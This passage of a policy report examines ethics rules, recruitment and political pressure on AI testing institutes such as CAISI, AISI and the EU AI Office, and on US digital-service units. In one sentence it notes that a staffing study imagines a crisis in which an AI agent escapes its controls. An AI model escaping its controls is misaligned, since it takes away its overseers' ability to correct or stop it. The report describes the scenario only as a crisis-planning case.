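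The legal opinion also rests on assumptions that fit a testing institute badly. The Office of Legal Counsel assumed a large, publicly traded company with many kinds of customers, and an employee who works on separate technology projects, does not make policy, and would step aside from anything affecting the company. It did not consider start-ups. It warned that a company's contract could be a problem if the contract made up a large part of a small agency's spending. CAISI is a very small agency, and most of its important relationships are with a few developers.

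Her position would be harder if the company were unlisted. She might need its permission to sell her shares, or be unable to find a buyer, and even a few hundred dollars of shares would require recusal or a waiver. Some people accept the loss. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, the researcher Jacob Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic. Collin Burns also gave up valuable Anthropic stock to lead CAISI, according to a former White House adviser quoted in a news report on longform.social, but the government replaced him almost at once.

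### How recusal shrinks a small team

Suppose a team of nine evaluators has three people who recently left company A, two from company B, one from company C and three from universities. All six industry recruits have sold their shares but are still in their first year, so six people can test A's next model, seven can test B's and eight can test C's.

The missing three probably best understand how A builds and tests its models. If two of them are also the team's only biologists, the team cannot check A's model for biological dangers without outside help. If the six recruits had kept their shares, and ethics officials decided that every test affected all the competing developers, only the three university researchers could work on any of the models.

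Longer stays reduce the loss. If people from A join at different times and stay for two years, about half of them will be in their first year at any moment, compared with about a quarter if they stay for four. An institute can also recruit from several companies and avoid relying on one company's former staff for any speciality. The former employees can still work on other developers' models and write general testing software.

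### The rules in Britain and the EU

Britain relies more on disclosure and departmental judgment. Civil servants must declare shareholdings that could conflict with their work and follow their department's instructions to keep, sell or manage them. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, agreed to give up conflicting investments when he became chair of the taskforce that grew into AISI. According to UK government transparency data, he gave up his shares in the AI companies Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, although the agreement did not require it. The sale price was set by the shares' value on the date he became chair, so he could not profit from any later rise.

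The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* cover the jobs civil servants take after they leave. Permanent secretaries and directors general, the two highest ranks, must apply for permission before taking any new job in the following two years. Their departments refer the applications to the Civil Service Commission for advice. More junior staff need permission in fewer cases, and their own department decides. For staff below the senior civil service, the requirement usually lasts a year. Most AISI researchers have base salaries below the senior civil service range, so DSIT would normally decide whether they could join a developer. DSIT also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, which gives it a reason not to offend them.

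The body that used to advise on senior cases had little power to enforce its advice. *Revolving-doors shakeup* (Markson, 2025) reports that its former chair, Eric Pickles, told MPs it was "next to useless". The government closed it in October 2025 and gave its civil service work to the Civil Service Commission. In *Advising on exits* (2026), the Commission announced a review of the rules and the first audits of how departments handle lower-grade cases. Those audits matter more for AISI than the change in who advises on senior cases, because most of its technical experts are in the lower grades. The Commission opened a public consultation on the process in June 2026.

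The EU's Staff Regulations bar officials from handling a matter in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence. Officials may not keep a stake in a company under their institution's authority if its size could impair their independence. For two years after leaving, they must tell the institution before taking a new job. If the job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. If the institution doesn't reply within 30 working days, it is deemed to have consented. Similar duties apply to contract agents, the kind of staff the EU AI Office is recruiting.

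Conflicts of interest could be especially damaging for the AI Office because it can impose fines. A company could challenge a fine in court by arguing that an investigator who had worked for a competitor was biased. The Office therefore needs a record of who worked on each case and what interests they had.

### Bringing in outsiders during a crisis

An emergency makes these problems worse, because a government may need help from people who still work for AI companies. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 study published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Institute for Law & AI, examines whether the US government could bring in such people within days or weeks. It draws on interviews with practitioners, reviews the legal routes for hiring, and describes seven possible crises, including an AI agent that escapes its controls and a cyberattack that uses a frontier model.

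The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the national laboratories have some AI expertise, but most of it is in companies, universities and nonprofits. Even the faster routes for hiring from outside government usually take three to six months. The most promising routes also have restrictions. Companies cannot lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and consultants are not allowed to do the work of regular employees.

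Ethics rules are a large obstacle for short appointments. Few people would sell valuable shares for a few weeks of government work. An agency can appoint short-term staff as special government employees, who may keep their outside salaries, but section 208 and the lifetime ban on representing others in a case they worked on still apply. According to the study, lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology read that ban very cautiously and advised staff that substantial work on a matter for the government would rule out work on the same matter back at the university.

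Security clearance causes another delay. A Secret clearance takes several months on average. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months, and often a year or more. Foreign citizens cannot get a normal clearance, although immigrants make up a large share of America's best AI researchers. Agencies differ in how they treat past drug use, and may take weeks or months to accept a clearance granted by another agency. For the researcher joining CAISI, the wait for clearance could overlap with her year away from her former employer's models. She could spend that time on unclassified tests of other companies' systems.

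The study also found that federal recruiters are often short-staffed and may not know enough about AI to judge candidates. During a crisis, several agencies might compete for the same expert, and the expert's company might refuse to release them because it would be dealing with the same emergency. It also normally takes a few weeks just to issue a new employee's building pass and computer.

Its six proposals are:

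- an inventory of the AI security experts each agency already has;
- a national reserve of outside experts whom the government vets and trains in advance;
- contracts that agencies can activate quickly;
- a new hiring authority, or an extension of the existing loan scheme to companies;
- faster and more consistent security clearances;
- more recruiters who understand AI.

The study presents the reserve as the most complete solution. But the reserve, like the Tech Force Reserve that Mahmood proposes, would not remove conflicts of interest. If a company's own model caused the crisis, section 208 would bar the people who knew most about it from much of the government's response. The study suggests waivers and "ethical walls", which keep people away from certain information and decisions. A simpler answer is to question the company's engineers as witnesses and have officials or reservists from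 elsewhere decide what to do.

Contracts may be faster still, because an agency can order work within weeks under an agreement signed in advance. But the personal conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees generally do not apply to contractors' staff. An agency in a hurry could end up giving some of its most sensitive work to the people with the fewest restrictions, unless it wrote its own disclosure and recusal terms into the contract.

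### Do officials favour future employers?

The "revolving door" is the movement of people between government and the companies it regulates. The clearest evidence that it can distort decisions comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) compares how patent examiners treated the firms that later hired them with how they treated other firms. The sample covered more than 10,000 examiners and a million applications, according to the patent attorneys Boult. About 1,000 of the examiners left to join law firms that file applications for inventors.

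Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to their future employers. In one test, examiners also struck out 1.42 fewer of these firms' claims, the statements that define what a patent covers. Other inventors later cited these patents less often, which suggests lower quality. The leniency was greatest when firms were hiring examiners and weaker in recessions. Examiners were also generous to other firms near the one that eventually hired them, perhaps because they wanted a job in that city and did not yet know who would offer it. This makes it less likely that they simply thought highly of one firm's work.

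Research on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, suggests the opposite. Ed deHaan and co-authors (2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured how hard the lawyers had pressed each case by factors such as the damages collected and whether the SEC sued the chief executive. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had generally been tougher. A tough record may have shown those firms how skilled the lawyers were. In Washington, however, the researchers found some signs of favouritism.

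Movement between regulators and industry is common. Over five years, former SEC staff filed 789 notices that they planned to represent outside companies before the agency, sometimes within days of leaving, according to Chicago Booth. The count doesn't measure whether they had been lenient with any company while at the SEC.

David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) studied bank regulators using a large collection of public career histories. More regulators left for private jobs when the economy was booming, and the best educated had particularly short stays. More people also moved between regulation and the private sector, in both directions, when enforcement was strict. They thought it more likely that banks wanted people who understood the rules than that banks were rewarding leniency with jobs, which would have made departures rise when enforcement was weak. Hiring for knowledge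 of the rules still gives regulators a bad incentive, to favour complicated rules that make their knowledge valuable.

The studies conflict partly because they cover different kinds of work. A patent examiner makes many obscure decisions largely alone, and the firms that benefit from those decisions can also offer the examiner a job. An SEC lawyer's toughness is public, and the lawyer's next employer is usually a law firm rather than the company accused of wrongdoing.

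AI testing has features of both. An evaluator decides how hard to push a model and how to score doubtful answers, and outsiders may never see those choices. The likely employers are the developers, several of which are based around San Francisco, where CAISI has staff. In these respects the patent study is the closer match. But a company's safety team might want to hire the person who found the worst flaw in its model. An institute can strengthen the incentive to find flaws by publishing serious findings with the evaluators' names, and weaken the incentive to go easy on a future employer by having a second person score a sample of every test.

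The banking study is mostly a warning about retention. AI companies are growing fast, so an institute should expect to lose some of its best-qualified people to them, even if none of those people has given a company favourable treatment. It should also watch for staff who make tests complicated mainly so that only they can understand them.

### Resign, or take leave?

Supporters of hiring from industry argue that an institute without such recruits would not know what to look for. The crisis-staffing study supports them, since frontier companies employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security. The people who move may also not be typical of their companies. Irving wrote that most people at AI companies mean well but face constant pressure to put speed ahead of caution, and that he joined AISI partly because he thought progress on safety was too slow. Someone who takes a large pay cut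 for that reason may be a stricter judge than a university researcher who hopes for a company grant.

Critics see the revolving door as a way for companies to buy influence. Dardari (2026), in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, argues that it helps the industry win weak regulation and government contracts. Her organisation, the Revolving Door Project, also publishes a list of officials who made the move. Companies hire from both parties' administrations. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* that OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, Army secretary under President Trump, two months after he resigned.

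Lists of job changes cannot show that anyone favoured a company while in office, and most of these cases involve senior officials who did not test models. But conflicts of interest among senior officials could undo careful rules for evaluators, because an evaluator who has sold all their shares may still work for an official who has kept theirs. Public Citizen's *How Industry Insiders Are Running the Department of Commerce* finds apparent conflicts of interest among more than a quarter of the senior officials President Trump appointed to CAISI's parent department.

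The two sides disagree most sharply about people who keep their company jobs. OPM argues that pay from earlier years is not a reward for government service just because it arrives during that service. In Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said that advising on AI while holding AI stock "would have been a no-go" there. Cynthia Brown, of the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, asked why the government wanted people "who may still be beholden to an outside employer". She did not object to hiring from industry, but said recruits should leave their jobs first.

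Both sides could still accept a recruit who resigns, sells the shares and does not work on the former employer's models for a year. An engineer who is on leave from a company and still vesting its shares may suit a department that wants help with its tax software, because the engineer can avoid the few decisions that affect the company. This arrangement does not suit a testing institute, because most of its work consists of such decisions.

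Resigning is expensive for the recruit, and CAISI could not afford to compensate many people for losing $600,000 in shares. It could look for researchers whose largest awards have already vested, or who are too early in their careers to have much to lose. Limits on where staff can work next are harder to agree on, because a long ban on joining any developer would deter many of the same candidates. A short ban on joining a company whose model the person had recently tested would deter fewer, especially if the institute kept paying them until the ban ended.

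## Why did some digital-service units fall and others survive?

Hiring, pay and ethics rules matter only while a unit exists. In the first four months of 2025, the Trump administration took over the US Digital Service and closed 18F, and the staff of the Defense Digital Service resigned. Similar units in Britain, Canada and Australia had lost founders or political patrons years earlier. They all survived, though often in a different part of government or with a narrower role.

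### January to April 2025

President Trump began with the US Digital Service on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), renamed it the US DOGE Service. The Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, was a cost-cutting effort led by the businessman Elon Musk. The order moved the unit out of the Office of Management and Budget and had its administrator report to the White House chief of staff. It also created a temporary organisation inside the unit to carry out the president's cost-cutting agenda, due to end on 4 July 2026. Agencies had to give the unit full access to their unclassified records and computer systems.

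The unit had more than 200 staff at the time. Associates of Trump and Musk interviewed them again within days, and on 14 February dozens received an unsigned email saying that the service "no longer has a need for your services". One dismissed employee estimated that about 50 people had lost their jobs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Dozens of employees at U.S. DOGE Service dismissed* (2025). Another knew of 29.

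On 25 February, 21 more staff resigned together. In their letter, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *21 legacy USDS staffers resign rather than work for DOGE* (2025), they alleged that several interviewers had refused to identify themselves and had asked about political loyalty. The signatories refused to "carry out or legitimize DOGE's actions". The White House replied that career staff who did not align with the president were not welcome.

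By July the original unit was down to about 25 people, according to one anonymous estimate in Nextgov/FCW's *The U.S. DOGE Service is still hiring* (2025). If that is right, the February dismissals and the joint resignation explain fewer than half of the departures. The rest left more quietly, and agencies with unfinished projects struggled to staff them.

18F was the next unit to fall. In late January Thomas Shedd, who had worked for Musk at Tesla for eight years, became head of its parent office, TTS. On 1 February Musk posted that 18F had been "deleted", although it was still operating. Its staff spent the month arguing with Shedd, including over his request for full access to TTS computer systems, according to *Appeal of Terminations and Request for Processing as Class Appeal* (2025), a legal filing by former 18F employees.

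Shedd announced the closure by email at about 1 a.m. on Saturday 1 March. GSA used a reduction in force, the formal procedure US agencies use to abolish posts and lay off the people in them. About 90 people lost their jobs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F*, though a GSA employee told Federal News Network it was 85. They had 60 days' notice but lost email access immediately. FedScoop's *GSA shutters 18F, possibly leaving agencies in the lurch* lists improvements to weather.gov and projects for the Justice Department among the work they left behind.

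The Defense Digital Service was down to 14 people by April. Its director, Jennifer Hay, planned to leave by 1 May. Eleven of her staff were taking deferred resignation, which let federal employees stop work and keep their pay for several months, and two others were also leaving (WLS-AM 2025, citing Politico). Hay had expected her team to help DOGE automate the Pentagon and adopt AI. Chatterjee, in *Pentagon's 'SWAT team of nerds' resigns en masse*, attributes the departures to pressure from DOGE. The Pentagon did not need to abolish the unit, and said its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would absorb the work.

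### What remained by late 2026

The DOGE Service still existed in April 2026 and was growing again. Its permanent team had grown from about 70 people in January to roughly 90, according to FedScoop's *US DOGE Service is alive and growing, organization official says* (2026). The team works on agencies' technology, including online passport renewal and veterans' benefits, according to its acting administrator, Amy Gleason. That sounds much like the old US Digital Service, and some of the old service's work has continued. But most of its staff have left, and one of its former engineers told Nextgov that "this is a different organization".

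The temporary organisation ended on schedule in July. The president's order does not end the permanent unit, the DOGE Service (GAO, *DOGE*, 2026), but its future is still uncertain. The administration asked for $35 million for the unit for 2027, down from $45 million a year earlier, and Gleason has taken a second job running a health technology office (Bogardus and Waldman, *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th*, 2026).

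18F and the Defense Digital Service are gone. TTS survives, with products that began at 18F, such as Login.gov. Sam Corcos, a DOGE alumnus who is also the Treasury's chief information officer, has led TTS since August 2026 (Will, 2026, *DOGE alum, Treasury CIO Corcos adds three GSA jobs to his portfolio*).

Elizabeth Linos, a public management professor at Harvard, told Bogardus and Waldman that DOGE had made it harder to persuade the next generation to work in government. The strong early interest in Tech Force suggests that many would still consider it. But people who fill in an online form haven't committed to taking a job, and experienced engineers who saw colleagues dismissed by email may be harder to win back than new graduates.

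### Why did GSA close 18F?

Shedd called 18F "non-critical" and wrote that the decision to close it came with "explicit direction from the top levels of leadership" in the administration and GSA. He cited the president's 11 February order to shrink the workforce and a GSA instruction to cut "non-essential consulting", which GSA defined as work that "merely generates a report, research, coaching or an artifact". Federal News Network objected that 18F clearly did more than this because it also built software.

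GSA had better arguments for closing 18F than the ones Shedd gave in his announcement. 18F had lost money for years, ignored its own agency's lawyers and produced Login.gov, whose managers misled customers about security. Shedd may have left these complaints out because most of them were old. By 2025 the unit charged $250 an hour, and its former staff say in the 18F appeal that it mostly paid for itself and had more requests than it could accept. They have a stake in those claims because they are suing to get their jobs back, but Federal News Network also found that 18F had regained some of its customers' trust.

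Musk's complaint about 18F was political. He declared the unit "deleted" while reposting an account that called it a "far left government computer office" and pointed to its work on Direct File. A day earlier, the Daily Wire, a conservative news site, published an article naming many of the unit's gay and transgender staff. The appeal argues that GSA chose 18F in retaliation for its employees' perceived politics, their support for diversity programmes and their objections to DOGE's access to data.

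18F's staff replied in a public statement, quoted by Willison in *18f.org*, that the unit did "exactly the type of work that DOGE claims to want". Lindsay Young, its director, wrote in a post reported by MeriTalk that 18F had become a target because it proved government could be fixed.

Young's explanation is flattering to 18F, and the unit was far from the only one affected. GSA had told its managers to halve their spending, and a dozen senior executives left another part of the agency the day before the closure. But some later events are hard to explain as part of an efficiency drive. According to the appeal, GSA began advertising jobs much like the abolished ones within about 30 days. By the end of the year, the administration was trying to recruit 1,000 technologists through Tech Force.

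### Britain, Canada and Australia

GDS lost both its main protectors in 2015. Francis Maude, the minister who had backed its spending controls, left the Cabinet Office in May. Mike Bracken, its first head, left that autumn, and several senior colleagues went too. In November the Treasury still gave GDS about £450 million for the next four years, up from about £305 million over the previous five, though many people had expected departments to take back control.

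GDS then lost powers more slowly. It lost responsibility for data policy to another department in 2018. In 2021 ministers created a separate Central Digital and Data Office, which took over technology strategy, standards and spending controls and left GDS to run shared products such as GOV.UK. The Labour government elected in 2024 moved both bodies to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In January 2025, the month Trump took over the US Digital Service, the UK government merged both bodies with its AI incubator and Geospatial Commission under the GDS name. The merger gave GDS its old powers back about ten years after its founders left.

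The Canadian Digital Service began in 2017 in the Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees spending and management across the federal government. Its first permanent chief executive, Aaron Snow, had run 18F. The minister who launched it, Scott Brison, resigned in early 2019. In 2023 the government moved the unit to Employment and Social Development Canada, which runs pensions, unemployment insurance and the Service Canada offices. The move took it away from the centre of government and closer to the services most Canadians use. The unit kept its name and its shared tools, such as GC Notify, which departments use to send emails and text messages.

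Australia's Digital Transformation Office opened in July 2015 under Malcolm Turnbull, then communications minister. Turnbull became prime minister two months later and moved the office into his own department. Even so, it clashed with other departments, which disliked its plan for a single government website. In October 2016, with Turnbull still in power, the government replaced it with a Digital Transformation Agency that would also supervise large technology projects. Paul Shetler, the first head, lost his post in the change and resigned within weeks. In 2021 the agency stopped running services and kept mainly policy and spending oversight. After a change of government in 2022, it moved to the finance minister's portfolio.

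| Unit | Legal basis | Funding | First patron | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | Presidential decision | Central technology budget from Congress | President Obama | Taken over in January 2025; about 90 staff in April 2026 |
| 18F | Decision by GSA | Fees from agencies and a loan from GSA | Dan Tangherlini, head of GSA | Abolished in March 2025 |
| Defense Digital Service | Decision by the defense secretary | Pentagon budget | Ash Carter, defense secretary | Staff resigned in spring 2025; parent office absorbed its work |
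| Government Digital Service | Ministerial decision | Departmental budget | Francis Maude, Cabinet Office minister | Lost powers from 2018; merged and enlarged in 2025 |
| Canadian Digital Service | Government decision | Departmental budget | Scott Brison, Treasury Board president | Moved to a service department in 2023 |
| Digital Transformation Office, later Agency | Order under Australia's Public Service Act | Own budget | Malcolm Turnbull, minister and then prime minister | Replaced in 2016; stopped running services in 2021 |

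### Six explanations for the American losses

These cases can show which explanations of why units last are too simple, but there are too few of them to settle the question. The three American cases are also not independent, because they happened under one administration within four months.

The lack of a statute was the most obvious weakness of these units, but it does not by itself explain which ones fell. *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Workforce Optimization Initiative* (2025), the order of 11 February, directed agencies to prioritise layoffs in offices whose functions were "not mandated by statute or other law". 18F was such an office, but Musk had declared it deleted ten days before the president signed the order. Login.gov and the US Digital Corps had no statutes either, and GSA kept both. None of the foreign units had its own act of parliament.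 No British prime minister since 2011 has wanted to abolish GDS, though any of them could have done so quickly.

Dependence on one patron only partly explains why some units fell. Eaves and Hartley conclude that 18F "flourished under supportive leadership but became vulnerable when that support waned". But 18F and the US Digital Service survived all of Trump's first term after President Obama left office in January 2017, and GDS lasted a decade after Maude left. Although a unit can evidently survive under indifferent leaders, 18F did not survive a hostile superior who had the power to close it.

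Closeness to the head of government is normally an advantage, and it gave the US Digital Service its influence over agencies. It also made the unit useful to Musk. A president can reorganise his own executive office by order, and the unit already had a budget, working relationships across government and ways to hire technologists quickly. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Begins Firing Workers at Federal IT Department* (2025) describes the unit as a vehicle for Musk to hire his own team. Being part of the president's office also helped to limit outside scrutiny. The administration has argued that public records laws do not cover DOGE's records, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog finds scant records of DOGE ethics training, financial disclosures*, and the president's office did not give GAO the training and disclosure records it requested.

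Distance from the White House did not save 18F. It had no general access to agencies' systems and no central budget worth taking, so the new leadership had little use for it and closed it. A unit's closeness to power seems to have affected how it was disrupted more than whether it was. In Australia, Turnbull had founded the digital office and was its patron as prime minister, but his own government still replaced it.

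Eaves and Hartley also blame cost recovery, which did bring 18F enemies and constant financial trouble. But 18F's worst losses came before mid-2016, and GSA kept it for almost nine more years. Charging fees should even have given 18F some protection when the government was looking for savings. An employee who billed half of 2,000 paid hours at $250 an hour would bring in $250,000 a year, probably close to the full cost of employing someone at the senior grades 18F used. Closing a unit that roughly covers its costs saves taxpayers little, and its customers may then pay a contractor for the same work. The US Digital Service, which got most of its money from Congress, fared little better than 18F.

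The early dismissals were quick because the appointments were easy to end. US Digital Service staff served terms of no more than four years, according to We the Builders, a group that publishes accounts by federal employees. The Daily Beast reported that when TTS laid off dozens of people in February, it seems to have chosen mainly those on short terms or still on probation. The closure of 18F was different, because GSA laid off both term and permanent employees. Sixteen people kept federal jobs because managers had already moved them elsewhere in GSA.

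Opposition from departments and suppliers mattered most in Australia, where departments' resistance helped to bring down the original office, and in Britain, where it limited what GDS could do. In the United States, contractors lobbied against 18F for years without getting it closed. There is little sign that they were behind its closure in 2025, when GSA was also cutting consultants' contracts. Agencies had no obvious reason to want 18F closed either, since they lost help with projects they had chosen to pay for.

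Running something that other departments rely on may offer more protection than any of these factors. GOV.UK and Login.gov would be very hard to switch off. 18F's consulting teams were easier to remove, because each project had only one customer. But this has exceptions too. The Treasury suspended Direct File after nearly 300,000 people used it in a single season, and Australia's agency has survived without running services.

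The countries differed mainly in what their incoming leaders wanted. When the governing party changed in London and Canberra, the new governments still wanted a central digital team, so they argued about its powers and location. Canada's unit has not been through a change of party, because the Liberals have governed throughout its life. In Washington, Musk and his allies distrusted the existing staff and wanted their own people in charge of federal technology. Because the American units had a weak legal position, Musk and his allies were able to act within weeks.

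### What a statute can protect

A statute would have given the US Digital Service some protection. According to an official quoted by GAO, the unit's structure and authorities come from the president's orders, which is why Trump could rewrite them on his first day. If Congress had written the unit's purpose into law, he would have had to put a cost-cutting operation elsewhere or risk losing in court. A statute can also require annual public reports and give auditors the right to see records.

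A statute cannot make a president appoint a good director or fill vacancies. The law that protects the Presidential Innovation Fellows programme did not stop the dismissal of individual fellows. A statute also protects an agency only if it is enforced. Congress established the US Agency for International Development in law in 1998, but the administration dismantled it in 2025.

Courts can intervene in layoffs, but they often do so late. On 9 May 2025 a federal judge in California found that the February order on layoffs probably exceeded the president's powers. 18F's 60-day notice period had ended ten days earlier. But GSA withdrew the layoff notices it had sent to two other TTS groups in April, according to Briefly's *GSA backs off planned layoffs within its technology team after court order*. In July the Supreme Court lifted the judge's later injunction, finding that the government would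 probably succeed in defending the February order, but it did not rule on any particular agency's layoffs.

### What a separate budget can protect

A parent department finds it harder to cut a unit's funding unnoticed when the unit has its own budget, as the US Digital Service did and 18F did not. But the budget stays with the organisation even if the people who built it leave. After the administration took over the US Digital Service and renamed it the DOGE Service, it asked Congress for $45 million for the unit, including pay for 150 employees.

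Congress can limit this by attaching conditions to the money. It can, for instance, restrict a sum to work on public services or require an agency to give notice before it moves the staff. Such conditions usually last a year at a time, and they work only if Congress is willing to enforce them, even against a president from the majority's own party.

### What civil service protection can protect

Ordinary job protection mainly stops managers from dismissing a particular person without good reason. A permanent federal employee who has finished probation is normally entitled to notice, a chance to reply and an appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which is supposed to be independent of the agencies.

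A reduction in force works differently because the agency is abolishing the post. The agency must normally rank the employees in a "competitive area" by type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance. Higher-ranked employees can sometimes take the job of someone ranked lower. GSA drew the competitive area around 18F alone and abolished every post in it, so there were no remaining posts to rank employees for. The former staff argue in their appeal that the area should have been wider, which would have let them compete for similar jobs elsewhere in TTS or GSA.

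The 18F appeal shows how slow the remedy is. About 80 former staff appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) in May 2025, according to Newsday. Trump had recently fired the board's chairwoman, and for much of that year it had too few members to issue final decisions. A surge of appeals over layoffs and dismissals of probationary employees also strained its resources, according to MSPB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report* (2026). A year after 18F closed, the appeal was still pending and many of the former staff had found other jobs, according to a 2026 statement by 18F alumni. Even if the former staff win, the board can award back pay and order GSA to reinstate individuals, but it can hardly reassemble the team.

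The protections are also getting weaker. Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges' Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the board, now under Republican control, made it easier to fire judges who work inside agencies. In July OPM moved to take over part of the appeals process for layoffs, according to a Government Executive news summary published beside Newhouse's *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE* (2026). OPM answers to the president, so employees would be asking one part of the administration to overrule another.

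The most important change is Schedule Policy/Career, a category of federal job for career employees who influence policy. President Trump created it as Schedule F in October 2020. Biden cancelled it three months later, and Trump revived it under the new name on 20 January 2025. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued the final rule in February 2026, and it took effect on 9 March. OPM expected it to cover about 50,000 jobs, or roughly 2% of the federal workforce.

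People in these posts keep their career status but can no longer appeal to the MSPB if an agency dismisses them. Agencies propose posts for the category, and the president must issue a further order to move any of them into it. The rule forbids agencies to use the category for political patronage. Supporters argue that an elected president must be able to remove officials who obstruct his policies, and that existing procedures make it too hard to dismiss poor performers. Unions have challenged the rule in court, arguing that officials who can be fired so easily will stop giving unwelcome advice.

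The rule would have made little difference to the digital-service units in 2025, because many of their staff already had weak protection and GSA did not need to dismiss 18F's permanent employees one by one. It matters more for a unit that tries to become safer by replacing short terms with permanent jobs. The rule would probably not cover an engineer who only writes software, but it could well cover the unit's director or a specialist who drafts standards for other agencies.

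## Have AI oversight bodies been better protected from politics?

At the start of 2025, CAISI and AISI had hardly more legal protection than 18F or the US Digital Service. Neither Congress nor Parliament had passed a law to establish them, so the governments that created them could also close them. Both still exist, but CAISI has since lost two directors, its permission to publish test results and much of its independence from the White House, and AISI lost early access to new American models for at least 17 days. The EU AI Office was given its powers by statute, which has kept them intact, but it does not have enough staff to use them.

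### CAISI survives 2025 under a new name

On President Trump's first day back in office, the Office of Personnel Management sent agencies a memo suggesting that they consider dismissing probationary employees. Most of these are new recruits, though some have recently changed agencies or become managers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025), virtually everyone at the institute that became CAISI was on probation. The institute was little more than a year old, so almost nobody had worked there long enough to gain ordinary job protection.

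The dismissals did not happen. The personnel office later amended the memo to say that it was not ordering agencies to fire anyone. The administration has not explained why it spared the institute, but the institute had supporters in both parties. A bipartisan House taskforce had recommended making its work permanent, and MeriTalk reports that the taskforce's Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, later drafted a bill to do so.

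In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, removed "safety" from the institute's name and added "innovation". He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer in July 2026 that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had under President Biden. Transformer also reported that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, still led CAISI's work on AI safety. The new name may even have helped CAISI, because it let the administration present an institute founded by Biden as its own.

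### Two accounts of Collin Burns's removal

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Within days he was no longer in the post, and the department's account of what happened differs from press reports.

The Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), reported that Burns started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Its anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defense secretary had declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. MeriTalk's summary of the Post's reporting adds that the White House acted once it realised where Burns had worked. Since Anthropic was his most recent employer, the department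 had probably not discussed the appointment properly with the White House.

According to the Commerce Department, Burns never took up the job. He was still completing his onboarding paperwork when the department selected Chris Fall, a scientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An official said the department had decided to go in a different direction. This account appeared in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published by the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. According to a note under the article, an earlier version described Burns as leaving CAISI, which implies that he had already joined.

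The accounts differ less on dates than on who made the decision and why, since someone in their first week can be at work and still filling in forms. The department gave no reason for its reversal. The Post's explanation fits the administration's dispute with Anthropic, but it relies on unnamed sources, and many later articles only repeat it. In either account, no law prevented the decision, and the director had no fixed term.

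Fall held the post for three months. The department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, and a Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary. The department's April announcement, as Mitchell quoted it, called him the "next Director" and gave no time limit. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

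### CAISI stops publishing

In May 2026, before Fall left, the Commerce Department removed the announcement of CAISI's newest testing agreements from its website without explanation.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI, directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), published by The Standing,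 an online tracker of government actions, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials responsible.

The government had a fair reason to keep some details of what a model can break into secret, because they could help attackers, but the order to CAISI went well beyond such details. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He pointed to CAISI's reports warning American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Budd supported the NSA's new role and wanted the two bodies to work together. By August, other members of Congress were also asking why the reports had stopped.

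CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence inside government either. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models apparently only days after CAISI had tested the technology, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on what it could do. But Transformer found that the outcome depended much more on a struggle between the president's advisers. It also found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the safety reports for their latest models, credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The public cannot tell whether CAISI found flaws that it reported only in classified form.

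### A line to the White House

CAISI got its third name in the autumn. NIST was using the president's term "super intelligence" on its general AI page by 30 September, and news agencies were using the centre's new name by 12 October.

On that day The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage CAISI six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal.

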